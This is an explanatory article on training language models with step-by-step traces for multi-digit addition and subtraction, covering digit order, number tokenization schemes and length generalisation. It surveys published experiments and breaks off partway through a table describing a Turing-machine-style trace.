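# Step-by-step training data for multi-digit arithmetic in language models, and how tokenisation affects it

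## How language models read and write numbers

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Arithmetic is an unusual task for such a network because each digit of an answer is either right or wrong, and early models that wrote fluent prose often failed to add two long numbers. One remedy is to train the model on text that works through the column sums and carries before giving the answer, instead of on bare lines such as "4867 + 5386 = 10253". Researchers call this written working a scratchpad, a chain of thought or a trace.

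How much a step-by-step trace helps a model learn arithmetic depends partly on the tokenizer, the fixed procedure that cuts text into pieces (tokens) before the network receives it. One tokenizer splits 4867 into four tokens and another splits it into two, so what the model has to learn from the same trace differs. Researchers test whether a model trained on traces adds, subtracts and multiplies correctly, and whether it still does so on numbers longer than any in its training data.

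### One token per pass

Language models work by next-token prediction. The network uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the list of all tokens it can handle. The program around it picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Each run is called a forward pass. Writing 10253 takes five forward passes if every digit is a token, and two if the tokenizer splits the number into 102 and 53.

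Training follows the same pattern, but on text that is already written. At each position, the training program compares the network's probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the network's weights (its millions or billions of internal numbers) to make that token more probable. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) explain how this affects arithmetic in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*. If 578 is one token, the model has to predict all three digits in a single pass, and the correction doesn't show which digit was wrong. If 578 is three tokens, each digit gets its own pass and its own correction. A random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching the three-digit token and a 1 in 10 chance of matching a single digit.

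In each forward pass, a model runs through a fixed number of layers, whatever the problem. Baeumel and colleagues used four layers for their small addition models; Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026), in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, used 24 for models with 1.27 billion weights. A layer processes all the tokens at once, but it can only build on what earlier layers have finished. When each step of a calculation needs the result of the one before, a single pass can therefore complete only a fixed number of steps, whether the numbers have three digits or three hundred. This limit applies only to steps that must happen in sequence, and some calculations have shortcuts that replace a long chain with a few steps done in parallel. A trace allows longer chains because each token of working becomes input to the next pass. A model that writes forty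 tokens before its answer has gone through its layers forty times and can use intermediate results from the text.

Some experimenters train a model from scratch on arithmetic alone, starting from random weights and often using a very small network. Others fine-tune a pretrained model, which is one already trained on a large body of general text, by continuing its training on arithmetic. A fine-tuned model starts with whatever arithmetic it learned in pretraining and normally keeps its original tokenizer.

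### Carries and digit order

Number the columns from the right and write $a_i$ and $b_i$ for the two digits in column $i$. With $c_i$ for the carry that arrives there (and $c_1 = 0$), long addition is

$$s_i = (a_i + b_i + c_i) \bmod 10, \qquad c_{i+1} = 1 \text{ if } a_i + b_i + c_i \ge 10, \text{ otherwise } 0.$$

For 4867 + 5386, the units add up to 13, so 3 goes down and 1 carries. Including the carries, the tens then add up to 15, the hundreds to 12 and the thousands to 10. The result is 10253, and the procedure produces the leading 1 last.

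In ordinary notation, the model has to write that 1 first. Training examples in this order, with only a problem and an answer, are in the plain format. No carry has been written when the model produces the first answer token, so it has to work out the relevant ones inside one forward pass. How many columns it has to check depends on their sums. A column whose two digits sum to 10 or more always sends a carry, one that sums to 8 or less never does, and one that sums to exactly 9 sends a carry only if it receives one. In the example, the thousands (4 + 5) sum to 9, but the hundreds (8 + 3) sum to 11, so the model doesn't need to check any further. In other cases it has to check every column. For example, 4444 + 5555 is 9999, while 4445 + 5555 is 10000, so a change in the last digit of one operand changes every digit of the answer.

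A shortcut for finding the carry into a column is to look right to the nearest column that does not sum to 9; a carry arrives exactly when that column sums to 10 or more. A network could in principle do this search in a few layers, so the plain format is harder to learn but not impossible. Random test problems also hide the difficulty. Ten of the hundred possible digit pairs sum to 9, so fewer than 2% of random twenty-digit sums contain three such columns in a row. A model that checks only the three columns to the right will therefore score very well on random problems without having learned addition.

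The reversed format writes the answer with its units digit first, so 10253 becomes 35201. To write each digit, the model needs only the digits in that column and the carry from the previous column, which it can work out. The carry is 1 if the two digits in the previous column sum to at least 10, or if they sum to 9 and the answer digit just written is 0. The model therefore looks back at the same small number of digits at each step, however long the numbers are. A trace can also include each carry explicitly.

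### How numbers become tokens

Most vocabularies come from byte-pair encoding. It starts with single characters (strictly, bytes), finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a large sample of text, merges that pair into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a preset size. The tokeniser then applies the same merges to new text in the same order.

Frequent words end up as single tokens, which is useful, but for numbers this means the vocabulary reflects which digit strings people happen to type. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) maps all the three-digit strings in GPT-3's tokenizer and shows that 710 has its own token but 711 does not. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that GPT-2 has single tokens for 819 of the thousand numbers from 0 to 999. *Right to Left Integer Tokenization* (Buckley, 2024) notes that years from about 1930 to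 2020 also got their own tokens. Four-digit numbers are split irregularly too. *bpe blues +* gives 2500 as one token, 3500 as 35|00 and 4500 as 4|500, so the hundreds digit 5 ends a token in 3500 and begins one in 4500. Two operands of equal length may therefore be split in different places, and the model has to learn the same addition fact separately for many different splits.

Later developers kept byte-pair encoding but added a rule that first splits the text into chunks, and no merge may cross a chunk boundary. A rule that isolates every digit produces single-digit tokens. One that groups digits in runs of up to three produces 1,110 different tokens of one to three digits, because 7, 07 and 007 are different strings. Such a rule normally works from the left, so 1337 becomes 133|7, an example from *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025).

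Grouping digits from the right, as people do with commas, takes extra engineering. Arcee wanted each three-digit token in its model Trinity Large to stand for a fixed place value. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) says that the company's first search pattern took minutes on single documents with very long digit strings and had to be replaced with a three-stage procedure. A grouping rule sets only an upper limit on token size. *TokEval* (2026) describes tokenizers whose rule permits groups of three but whose vocabulary contains no number longer than one digit.

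### The same sum in three schemes

With single-digit tokens, the example is split into 4|8|6|7 + 5|3|8|6 = 1|0|2|5|3. Left-to-right grouping gives 486|7 + 538|6 = 102|53, and right-to-left grouping gives 4|867 + 5|386 = 10|253. The table shows what each output token depends on.

| Scheme | Output token | Operand digits in the same places | Carry needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single digits | 1, then 0 | 4 and 5 | from the hundreds |
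| | 2 | 8 and 3 | from the tens |
| | 5 | 6 and 8 | from the units |
| | 3 | 7 and 6 | none |
| Left-to-right threes | 102 | the 48 of 486 and the 53 of 538 | from the tens |
| | 53 | the 6 of 486 with 7, and the 8 of 538 with 6 | none |
| Right-to-left threes | 10 | 4 and 5 | from 867 + 386 |
| | 253 | 867 and 386 | none |

Right-to-left grouping keeps the structure of column addition, but each column is three digits wide. In 4867 + 5386 = 10253, the last token of the answer is 253, which is 867 + 386 = 1253 without its leading 1. The first token is 10, which is 4 + 5 plus that carried 1.

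Left-to-right grouping breaks this structure. In 4867 + 5386, adding the front tokens gives 486 + 538 = 1024, and the carry from 7 + 6 makes it 1025, which is too long for one token. The model has to write 102 and put the 5 in the next token, before the 3. The operands are split between tens and units, but the answer is split between hundreds and tens. In 4867 + 5012 = 9879 there is no final carry, so the answer splits as 987|9 and lines up with the operands. The model therefore has to get the answer's length right before it writes anything. Operands of unequal length are misaligned from the start. Singh and Strouse found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were clearly more accurate when commas forced right-to-left grouping.

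Wider columns are harder to learn in either direction. With single digits there are 100 pairs to learn, or 200 cases counting an incoming carry. With three-digit tokens there are a million pairs. A model will never encounter them all often enough to memorise them, so it has to find some regularity among them.

### What current models use

Both regular schemes are widely used. Meister and colleagues describe groups of one to three digits as the default in OpenAI's recent tokenizers, and Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026), in *How Long Is a Piece of String?*, found that GPT-4o, GPT-5 and the downloadable gpt-oss models share one tokenizer. Early versions of Meta's Llama used single digits, but Llama 3.1 uses groups of three, which Dietz and Klakow (2025), in *IGC*, report make a digit's place value harder to infer. According to *TokDrift* (2025), DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 and gpt-oss have adopted much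 the same rules. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) presents a Japanese project's tokenizer, trained from scratch, that still splits every number into single digits.

Claude's handling of numbers is harder to establish because Anthropic does not publish its tokenizer. Buckley asked Claude 3 to copy "1000" with a limit on the length of the reply. It produced "1" with a limit of two tokens and "1000" with a limit of three, which fits a split of 1|000 with one unexplained token in front. In September 2026, Desyatirikov (2026) measured how the token count grows as a number gets longer, in *Watermark Claims Under Test*. On both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, the count rose at the first digit and every third digit after it, up to the fortieth, which is good evidence for three digits per token. Desyatirikov takes the groups to start from the left, but grouping from the right would give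 the same counts. Buckley's result fits grouping from the right, but it may not apply to newer models because Anthropic changed the tokenizer with Claude Opus 4.7, as Willison (2026) noted in April in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*.

| Model family | Number tokens | Grouping | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to GPT-5, gpt-oss | up to three digits | left-to-right | Meister and colleagues; Roberts and colleagues |
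| Claude Haiku 4.5, Fable 5.1 | up to three digits | unsettled | Desyatirikov |
| Llama 3.1 | up to three digits | left-to-right | Dietz and Klakow |
| DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 | up to three digits | left-to-right | *TokDrift* |
| Arcee Trinity Large | up to three digits | right-to-left | *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* |
| Qwen 3, Gemma 2 | single digits | none | Altıntaş and colleagues |
| LLM-jp-4 | single digits | none | *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* |

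None of these sources covers GPT-6 or Gemini 4. For Google's older Gemini 1.5 Pro, Buckley lists left-to-right groups of three.

### Numbers longer than any in training

Length generalisation is the ability to solve problems whose operands have more digits than any in training. For example, a model trained to add numbers of up to ten digits shows it by adding twenty-digit numbers correctly, not just new ten-digit ones. The usual measure is exact-match accuracy, the share of problems in which every digit of the answer is right. Even a small error rate per token lowers this share considerably. If each token is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, a twenty-token answer is entirely right 82% of the time. For a 200-token trace to be entirely right as often, each token must be right 99.9% of the time.

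Longer numbers also strain position encoding, the part of a transformer (the network design behind nearly all current language models) that marks each token's position. Attention, which moves information between tokens, matches them mainly by content and on its own barely distinguishes 4867 from 7684. Some models add a separate vector for each position. Many recent models, including those of Meister and colleagues, use rotary encoding, which rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle proportional to position. The match between two tokens then depends on the distance between them.

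That distance grows with the length of the operands. With single-digit tokens, the two digits in each column of "4867+5386" are five tokens apart; with twenty-digit operands, they are 21 apart. A model trained only on operands of up to ten digits never had to match digits more than 11 tokens apart, so on longer operands it may add digits correctly but pick the wrong ones to add. Three-digit tokens cut the distance for twenty-digit operands to eight tokens. Singh and Strouse hypothesise that three-digit tokens may also help length generalisation because a carry then crosses a token boundary only at every third digit.

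### What to ask of an experiment

Published results are often hard to compare because papers don't mention the tokenizer. Baeumel and colleagues reviewed 120 papers on numerical reasoning from the main language-processing conferences of 2024 and 2025. Only 11 stated how the tested models tokenize numbers, and 83 compared models that use single-digit tokens with models that use multi-digit tokens without mentioning the difference.

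The first detail to establish about an experiment is the tokeniser, and the second is the step format: what the trace contains, the order in which it gives the digits, and whether the model has to write it out at test time or was only trained on it. The training and test lengths need exact figures, since "up to five digits" can mislead. If an experimenter draws numbers evenly from 0 to 99,999, nine in ten have five digits and fewer than one in a hundred have three. High accuracy on lengths within the training range is not evidence of length generalisation.

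It also matters whether the model was pretrained. Training a small network from scratch isolates the effect of the data format. In a pretrained model, that effect is mixed with the effect of arithmetic seen during pretraining. Pretrained models such as Qwen 3 and Llama 3 also differ in tokenizer, training text and architecture, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the tokenizer. To avoid this problem, Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen models that differed only in their tokenizer.

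## Addition and subtraction written out one digit at a time

In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained language models to write out the steps of a long addition before giving the answer. They took models with 2 million to 1 billion weights, pretrained on web documents and dialogue, and fine-tuned them on 100,000 addition problems with operands of one to eight digits. Some models were trained on only the problems and answers, and others were also given a trace of the steps in between. They tested the models on 10,000 new problems with operands of up to eight digits, 1,000 with nine-digit operands and 1,000 with ten-digit operands.

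A footnote in the paper explains why the digits in the examples have spaces between them: the spaces make the tokenizer turn each digit into a token of its own. The experiment therefore tests single-digit tokens, whatever number tokens the models had met in pretraining. For 29 + 57, the model learns to write these lines:

| Line | What happens |
|---|---|
| `2 9 + 5 7 , C: 0` | The problem, with no carry yet |
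| `2 + 5 , 6 C: 1` | 9 + 7 = 16, so 6 joins the answer and 1 carries |
| `, 8 6 C: 0` | 2 + 5 + 1 = 8, with no carry |
| `0 8 6` | The last carry goes in front |
| `8 6` | The answer |

Each line drops one column from the operands and adds one digit to the front of the answer. The latest line always contains everything the next step needs (the remaining columns, the answer so far and the carry), so the model can ignore the older lines. However, the model has to copy the remaining columns and the answer so far into every new line. An eight-digit sum takes nine lines containing 108 operand and answer digits, and a ten-digit sum takes eleven lines containing 165, so testing a model on longer numbers also tests it on much longer traces.

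Above a certain size, the models with a trace solved problems of up to eight digits, while those without one failed even at 1 billion parameters. On nine and ten digits, the models without a trace failed completely, but the accuracy of those with a trace rose steadily with model size.

A trace gives the model extra forward passes and keeps intermediate results in the text. Nye and colleagues suggest that it also helps because writing a result down forces it to be an exact digit, which should stop small inaccuracies from building up over many steps. The researchers could also read the traces, find common mistakes and revise the format.

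The comparison doesn't separate the effect of writing down the carries from the effect of digit order. The trace makes the model work from the units upwards, while the models without a trace had to begin with the leading digit, and perhaps the change of order would have been enough. Nobody knows how much addition these models had already learned from web text during pretraining, which also complicates the comparison.

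### Four ways to write the same sum

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) addressed both points in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*. They trained a six-layer network with 10.6 million weights from scratch, so it had no earlier arithmetic to draw on, and they included the reversed format in the comparison. Each character, including each digit, was a separate token, and the network had a learned vector for each position. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose number tokens raise separate problems. The conference version (Lee, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2024) added several control experiments.

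The main task was addition with operands of up to three digits. Drawing operands uniformly at random would have produced very few short numbers, so Lee and colleagues balanced the training set. Its 10,000 examples consisted of all 100 one-digit sums, 900 two-digit sums and 9,000 three-digit sums, with equal shares of sums with zero, one, two and three carries. The 10,000 test problems were drawn uniformly at random from sums not in the training set.

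They wrote each problem in four formats. For 128 + 367 = 495, the three shorter ones are:

| Format | Text |
|---|---|
| Plain | `128+367=495` |
| Reversed | `$128+367=594$` |
| Simplified trace | `A->5 , C->1`, then `A->9 , C->0`, then `A->4 , C->0`, then `495` |

In the traces, A is an answer digit and C is the carry that leaves the column. The detailed trace contains the same information and much more. It first lists the digits of both operands and states how many there are, as in `[1,2,8] has 3 digits`. It then has one line for each column:

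| Column | Line of the detailed trace |
|---|---|
| Units | `[1,2,8] + [3,6,7] , A=[] , C=0 , 8+7+0=15 , A->5 , C->1` |
| Tens | `[1,2] + [3,6] , A=[5] , C=1 , 2+6+1=9 , A->9 , C->0` |
| Hundreds | `[1] + [3] , A=[9,5] , C=0 , 1+3+0=4 , A->4 , C->0` |
| None left | `[] + [] , A=[4,9,5] , C=0 , END` |

The model then writes `4 9 5`. Like the trace of Nye and colleagues, this trace copies the shrinking operands from line to line. The simplified trace never repeats the operands, so the model has to get the digits for each new column from the original problem.

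The more detail the training text contained, the fewer examples the model needed. Lee and colleagues got perfect three-digit addition from 1,000 examples with the detailed trace and from 2,000 with the simplified trace. The reversed format took more than twice as many as the simplified trace, and the plain format never reached 100%. Reversing the digits is therefore enough for perfect accuracy at this length, and writing out the carries mainly reduces the number of examples needed.

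The ranking flips when the cost is in tokens. Lee and colleagues counted the average length of an example in each format, and multiplying by the number of examples gives the size of the training set:

| Format | Examples needed | Tokens per example | Tokens in the training set | Tokens the model writes per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | never perfect | 13 | – | 5 |
| Reversed | over 4,000 | 15 | over 60,000 | 6 |
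| Simplified trace | 2,000 | 64 | 128,000 | 41 |
| Detailed trace | 1,000 | 281 | 281,000 | 258 |

By this measure, the reversed format requires the least training. It also takes far less computation to use, with six forward passes for a three-digit sum compared with 258 for the detailed trace.

"Examples needed" here means different sums, and the model saw each of them many times. The listed settings for the plain format are 5,000 training steps, each with 256 sequences of 256 characters, which is about 328 million characters, or roughly 2,500 passes through a set of 10,000 plain examples. Nye and colleagues trained for 5,000 steps of 32 examples, so they went through their 100,000 sums less than twice. The model needs only 1,000 different examples when the steps are explicit, but this doesn't mean that a model would learn addition from 1,000 lines seen once each in a large body of text.

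### Why the plain format falls short

Lee and colleagues attribute the plain format's failure to digit order, since the leading digit of the answer can depend on every digit of both operands. Digit order is surely part of the cause, but their own controls suggest that it can't fully explain the failure on three-digit sums.

In the main comparison, the reversed format has dollar signs at both ends of each example and the plain baseline does not. When Lee and colleagues added them to the plain format, accuracy with 10,000 examples rose from 88.2% to 97.8%. Padding the numbers with zeros to a fixed length had nearly the same effect (97.7%). The reversed format was still more accurate and needed fewer examples than the plain format with dollar signs, so digit order matters, but it explains only part of the gap in the main comparison.

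Oddly, the plain model also did worse on some shorter sums than on sums of two three-digit numbers, which are the hardest for carries. It was right on 97.0% of sums of two three-digit numbers, 61.2% of sums of a three-digit and a two-digit number, and only 27.8% of sums of a two-digit and a one-digit number. If operands are drawn uniformly at random, about four fifths of the problems have two three-digit operands, yet by these figures they would account for only about a third of the mistakes. Lee and colleagues suspect that the training set still contained too few pairs of short numbers and of numbers with unequal lengths. The reversed format scored at least 94% on every combination of lengths.

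Digit order matters more as the operands get longer. Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison with sums of up to five, seven and ten digits. The plain format needed more examples as the number of digits grew, while the reversed format and both traces needed roughly the same number throughout. This is the expected result if the plain model has to learn a larger function for each added digit, while the others only have to apply the same step once more.

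### Two traces for subtraction

Subtraction adds a difficulty, because the answer may be negative. Lee and colleagues wrote two detailed traces for it, again for operands of up to three digits. One subtracts column by column, borrows where it has to, and sorts out the sign at the end. The other does what most people learn at school: it checks which number is larger, swaps them if necessary, and puts a minus sign in front. For 128 − 367 the two run as follows:

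| Stage | Sign at the end | Comparison at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Before the columns | nothing | 128 < 367, so work out −(367 − 128) |
| Units | 8 − 7 = 1 | 7 − 8 + 10 = 9, borrow 1 |
| Tens | 2 − 6 + 10 = 6, borrow 1 | 6 − 2 − 1 = 3 |
| Hundreds | 1 − 3 − 1 = −3 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| After the columns | −300 + 61 = −239 | −239 |

After 10,000 examples, accuracy on the test problems was 100% with the trace that leaves the sign to the end and 89.9% with the trace that compares the numbers first. Without a trace, accuracy was 99.6% in the reversed format and 80.5% in the plain format, so the trace that compares first did worse than the reversed format but better than the plain one.

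Most mistakes in the weaker trace came from the comparison. The model picked the wrong number as the larger and then carried out the column steps correctly. Lee and colleagues conclude that a trace helps when it breaks the problem into simple steps, and comparing two whole numbers is not simple. To produce the "<" sign, the model must account for the lengths of both numbers and find the first place where they differ, all in one forward pass. In the other trace, the model gets the sign of the answer from the subtraction in the last column.

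The result for the reversed format complicates this explanation. In that format, 226 − 598 = −372 becomes `273-`, with the minus sign last. But the first digit already depends on which number is larger. It is 2 here because 8 − 6 = 2, whereas for 626 − 598 it would be 8. The reversed model therefore has to compare the numbers before it writes anything, and it was wrong on only 0.4% of problems, so a network of this size can compare three-digit numbers. The difference may arise because the comparison determines nearly every token of a reversed answer, but only one sign among a couple of hundred tokens in the detailed trace, where it is a tiny part of what training corrects.

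The better trace has a weakness that a three-digit test won't reveal. The model does the last step, −300 + 61, without any working. Three-digit operands produce only about 2,000 different subtractions of this kind, but with ten-digit operands the remainder would have nine digits, and the model would need to write out the working for this step too.

### Traces with wrong steps

A model that writes correct steps and then a correct answer may not have used the steps to get the answer. Lee and colleagues tested this by training on simplified traces in which they randomised the answer digits, the carries or both, but left the final answer correct. For 686 + 886 = 1572, the correct trace has the digits 2, 7 and 5, each with a carry of 1. One corrupted trace has the digits 8, 1 and 2, with carries of 1, 0 and 1, but still ends with 1572.

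The models trained on corrupted traces needed more examples, but with enough of them they too reached full accuracy on both addition and subtraction. When both parts of the trace are random, the steps contain no information about the answer, so the model must have worked it out from the operands and learned to ignore the trace. Correct steps made learning faster but weren't necessary, so a correct answer after a well-formed trace is only weak evidence that the model used the trace to reach it.

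These models' full accuracy is surprising because they write the final answer with its leading digit first, as do the models trained on the plain format, which never reached full accuracy. The meaningless steps may have helped by giving the network more forward passes before the answer. The trace format also separates the problem from the answer more clearly, much as the dollar signs do, and its listed settings have ten times as many training steps, though with smaller batches. Either difference may also have helped. None of the controls distinguishes between these explanations.

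The content of the steps accounts for much of the reduction in training examples, and the extra passes can't be the main benefit of a correct trace. Lee and colleagues replaced the steps of the detailed trace with a row of "#" signs in one run and with random characters in another. In both runs the model had about as much text to write as with the real trace, but it needed more examples to learn addition.

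In a related experiment, Lee and colleagues tested how models without a trace use their own earlier output. They gave trained models a three-digit sum with the first two answer digits changed to wrong ones, then looked at the third digit each model wrote. The reversed model's third digit was exactly right 81% of the time and never off by more than 1. This is the pattern to expect from column addition. The model adds the correct two digits and uses the previous answer digit only to infer the carry, so a wrong previous digit can change the result by at most 1.

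The plain model did much worse, with 50% exactly right. The third digit of the answer is the units digit, which depends only on the units digits of the two operands. A model that had learned column addition would have ignored the wrong digits before it. When the change was small (the second digit off by 1), the plain model was right 99.9% of the time, so it had learned the units column, but in a way that fails when the earlier part of the answer looks unfamiliar.

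### Lengths missing from training

Models can usually add numbers that were missing from their training data. Lee and colleagues removed 500 of the thousand numbers up to three digits from the training set. Neither model could have memorised the sums that involved these numbers, but the reversed model still scored 100% on them and the plain model 94%.

Lee and colleagues found that their models failed on lengths missing from the training data. They removed every sum with a two-digit operand from the balanced set of 10,000, which left 7,655 sums of one-digit and three-digit numbers in the reversed format. The model trained on these sums could not add four-digit numbers. It could not add two-digit numbers either, although it handled one-digit and three-digit numbers well. A model that had learned to add a column, carry and move to the next column would have had no trouble with two-digit numbers.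 In the plain format, a model trained on numbers of up to seven digits failed on eight-digit numbers.

The model trained on detailed traces failed in a more informative way. Lee and colleagues trained it on numbers of up to three digits, then gave it 8465 + 3541, which is 12006. It dropped the last digit of each number, listing the operands as `[8,4,6]` and `[3,5,1]`, and stated that each had three digits. It then added 846 and 351 correctly to get 1197.

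They then supplied more and more of the trace themselves. Given the correct lists of four digits, the model dropped the last digits on the next line and computed 846 + 354 = 1200. Given every step, including the finished list `[2,0,0,6]` and the final carry of 1, the model only had to copy out 1 2 0 0 6, but it wrote 1 2 0 6. Even with a complete worked example of a four-digit sum in the prompt, the model still cut the next problem down to three digits.

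So the model can still do column addition on the longer problem, but it doesn't copy the digits reliably. In training, every list of digits had at most three entries, and the model learned to produce lists of that length. This is a serious drawback for a trace that copies the operands on every line, since the model could drop a digit each time.

Nye and colleagues did see progress on nine and ten digits with a rather similar trace. Lee and colleagues point to model size, since those gains appeared only in models with more than 100 million weights, about ten times as many as in their own experiments. This would reconcile the two results, because the small models in the earlier experiment did badly on the longer sums too. But the models of Nye and colleagues had also been pretrained on text with lists and numbers of all lengths, and their training set had at least ten times as many sums. Their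 test was easier in proportion as well, since going from eight digits to nine lengthens the operands by an eighth, while going from three to four lengthens them by a third. No experiment in either paper varies these factors one at a time.

A small model can learn to add longer numbers from relatively few examples. Lee and colleagues took models that could add numbers of a given length and trained them further on a mixture that included numbers one digit longer. With the reversed format or either trace format, the models needed between 1,000 and 5,000 sums of the new length, and this figure barely changed as the numbers grew. With the plain format, they needed many more each time. When the further training contained only four-digit sums, the plain model lost all ability to add shorter numbers, while the model with the detailed trace kept it. This is consistent with the idea that the trace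 teaches the model a reusable step, even if the model can't extend that step to a new length without further training. Other researchers have since found step formats that do generalise to longer numbers.

### The order in which models learn the digits

*Shattered Compositionality* (Zhao, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model learns the digits of a sum in the order that a long addition trace writes them, starting with the units. Zhao, Sharma and colleagues measured the error in each digit of the answer throughout training. Their network had the same design and size as Lee and colleagues' and also used single-digit tokens. The task was harder because each sum had four operands, as in 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1740. Each operand was drawn uniformly from 0 to 999 in both training and testing.

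The network learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, the tens and finally the units, in both the plain format and the reversed format, where it has to write the units first. The reversed format slowed training down, whereas it sped up training on sums of two numbers in the experiments of Lee and colleagues. The model's answers were close to the correct sum long before all the digits were right, and the typical error shrank as training went on.

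Zhao and colleagues attribute this to how easily each pattern can be detected in the training data. In the units column, if three of the four digits are known and the fourth is random, the last digit of their sum is still equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so a network that uses only some of the digits predicts it no better than chance. The leading digit of the answer is easier to learn because a single large operand already makes a large total more likely. Once the network can predict the higher digits, the carries help it learn the lower columns. For instance, if a column produces a carry of 3, its four digits must sum to between 30 and 36 (ignoring any carry into it), so each digit now gives some information about the result.

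An experiment by Zhao and colleagues supports this account. They trained a model on reversed sums with the thousands digit replaced by a random one. The other digits were all correct, and the model writes the lower ones before the thousands digit. Yet after 400,000 training steps, the error rate for most of the lower digits was still around 90%, no better than guessing. The result was the same when they kept the correct thousands digit in the text but excluded it from the training signal, so interference from the random digits cannot be the whole explanation.

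They then tried two traces. Both sort the digits by place value, so that the sum above, 349 + 102 + 382 + 907, becomes

`100(3+1+3+9)+10(4+0+8+0)+1(9+2+2+7)`

The shorter trace goes straight from there to 1740. The longer one first adds up each bracket and writes `100(16)+10(12)+1(20)`.

| Training text | Training steps needed | Order of learning |
|---|---|---|
| No trace | about 60,000 | thousands down to units |
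| Digits sorted by place | 10,000 | higher digits before lower ones |
| Digits sorted by place, then column sums | 1,000 | thousands first, the other three almost together |

Writing out the column sums thus cut the number of training steps about sixtyfold, though it also made each example several times longer. This trace probably helps most because adding four digits is a small task that the network can learn separately for each column, and the text gives the correct sum as a target. But neither trace produced the units-first order of long addition.

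It remains open whether any trace could do so, because these two imitate long addition poorly. They start with the hundreds, never write a carry, and give the answer's leading digit first. At the end of the longer trace, the model still has to add 1600, 120 and 20 without further working. The traces of Nye and colleagues and of Lee and colleagues go from right to left and state each carry. Zhao and colleagues did not test a trace of that kind, but they list closer supervision of column sums and carries among the things to try next.

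Models can also reach high accuracy despite the learning order, at least within the trained range. Zhao and colleagues trained reversed-format models without a trace on sums of two, three and four numbers, and tested them on sums in which every column produces the largest possible carry. The two-number model was right 99.99% of the time and the four-number model 95.2%. All of these operands had three digits, so the test doesn't show how accurate a model that learned from the top down would be on longer ones.

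## Step formats that extend addition to longer numbers

Training a model on traces does not by itself teach it to solve longer problems. Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* using LaMDA, a family of Google language models pretrained on general text. They used two tasks simpler than addition. In the parity task, the model reads a string of ones and zeros and decides whether the number of ones is even or odd. In the variable assignment task, the model reads a short Python program that sets variables to true or false, then works out the value of the last variable.

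The parity trace gives the running answer after each bit. For `1 1 0 1 1 0 1 1` it is `1 0 0 1 0 0 1 0`, and the final 0 means "even". The spaces probably make each bit a separate token. Anil and colleagues fine-tuned models on strings of up to about 20 bits and tested them on strings of up to 40. The models did nearly perfectly on the lengths they were trained on and badly on longer strings, much like models fine-tuned without a trace.

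On long strings, the model made mistakes even in the first few steps, which it got right on short strings, so the length of the trace alone doesn't explain the failure. Anil and colleagues concluded that the model had not learned to find the right bit when more bits surrounded it. Adding dummy tokens to keep each bit at a constant distance from its step helped but didn't solve the problem.

Few-shot prompting, which puts a few worked examples before the question and leaves the model's weights unchanged, worked better. Anil and colleagues rewrote parity as a story about a coin, with lines such as "(6) Then Tristan flips", and the trace had a matching line for each, such as "(6) After Tristan flips, coin becomes tails". Given examples with three or four flips, the largest LaMDA model (128 billion weights) could write correct traces for up to 20 flips, though not every time.

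The numbers and names in the coin story make each step easy to match to its line in the question, which may explain part of the improvement. But they can't explain all of it, because fine-tuning on the same story without examples in the prompt made the model worse on the longest problems than before. Fine-tuning with examples in the prompt improved accuracy at all lengths on the coin task, but not on variable assignment. Anil and colleagues suspect that the pretrained model can already extend a pattern, and that fine-tuning preserves this ability rather than creating it.

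### What each step has to look at

In the formats that do extend addition to longer numbers, each step depends on a fixed number of tokens that are either nearby or easy to find, however long the operands are. Each column of long addition needs two digits and a carry, and the difficulty is in finding the two digits.

*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) defines a task's "globality degree" as the smallest number of input tokens that a model has to look at, in addition to knowing how often each token occurs, to predict the output noticeably better than chance. Finding the parity of half the bits in a string has a high degree, because the model learns nothing about the answer until it has looked at all of those bits. If the model writes out a running answer, each step needs just two tokens (the previous answer and the next bit), and small transformers learned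 the task this way for strings of 400 bits.

However, each step of Anil and colleagues' parity trace also needs only two tokens, and the trace failed on longer strings. Needing few tokens per step makes a task learnable at the lengths in the training data, but the model also needs a way of finding those tokens that works at other lengths.

Xiao and Liu (2024), in *A Theory for Length Generalization in Learning to Reason*, express this as a condition on distance. They define $R$ as the largest distance, over all problems and all steps, between two tokens that go into the same step. For 3 + 2 × 1, the first step uses 2, × and 1, so the distance is 2. If $R$ is finite, a window of $4R+1$ tokens is enough to tell whether the token in the middle belongs to the next step. The number of possible windows is finite, so a finite training set can contain all of them, which is enough to determine which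 tokens go into each step of a problem of any length. The operation must also have a finite number of cases, such as the 200 ways to add two digits and a carry.

In ordinary addition, $R$ is infinite because the digits in a column move further apart as the operands get longer. Xiao and Liu therefore give a weaker condition called $(n,r)$-consistency. The tokens for a step may be far apart, as long as $n$ windows of $r$ tokens each are always enough to determine which tokens come next. A specially marked digit meets this condition because the mark is visible in a small window. They state that the straightforward traces for addition and multiplication fail the condition and that reformulated ones satisfy it.

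Their theorems prove that a function with the right behaviour exists and that the training data determine it, but not that a transformer will learn it. The condition is therefore most useful for ruling out formats that leave the next step ambiguous.

### Recopying a shrinking problem

Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, designed a trace after the Turing machine, a theoretical computer that reads and changes one symbol at a time on a long tape. Each state of the tape is a copy of the one before with a small change, and the trace follows the same pattern. For 4324 + 139 it runs as follows, with a separator token between the lines:

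| Line | What happens |
|---|---|
| `4324+139` | The problem |
| `432e+13j(1,3)` | 4 + 9 = 13, so 1 carries and 3 joins the answer |
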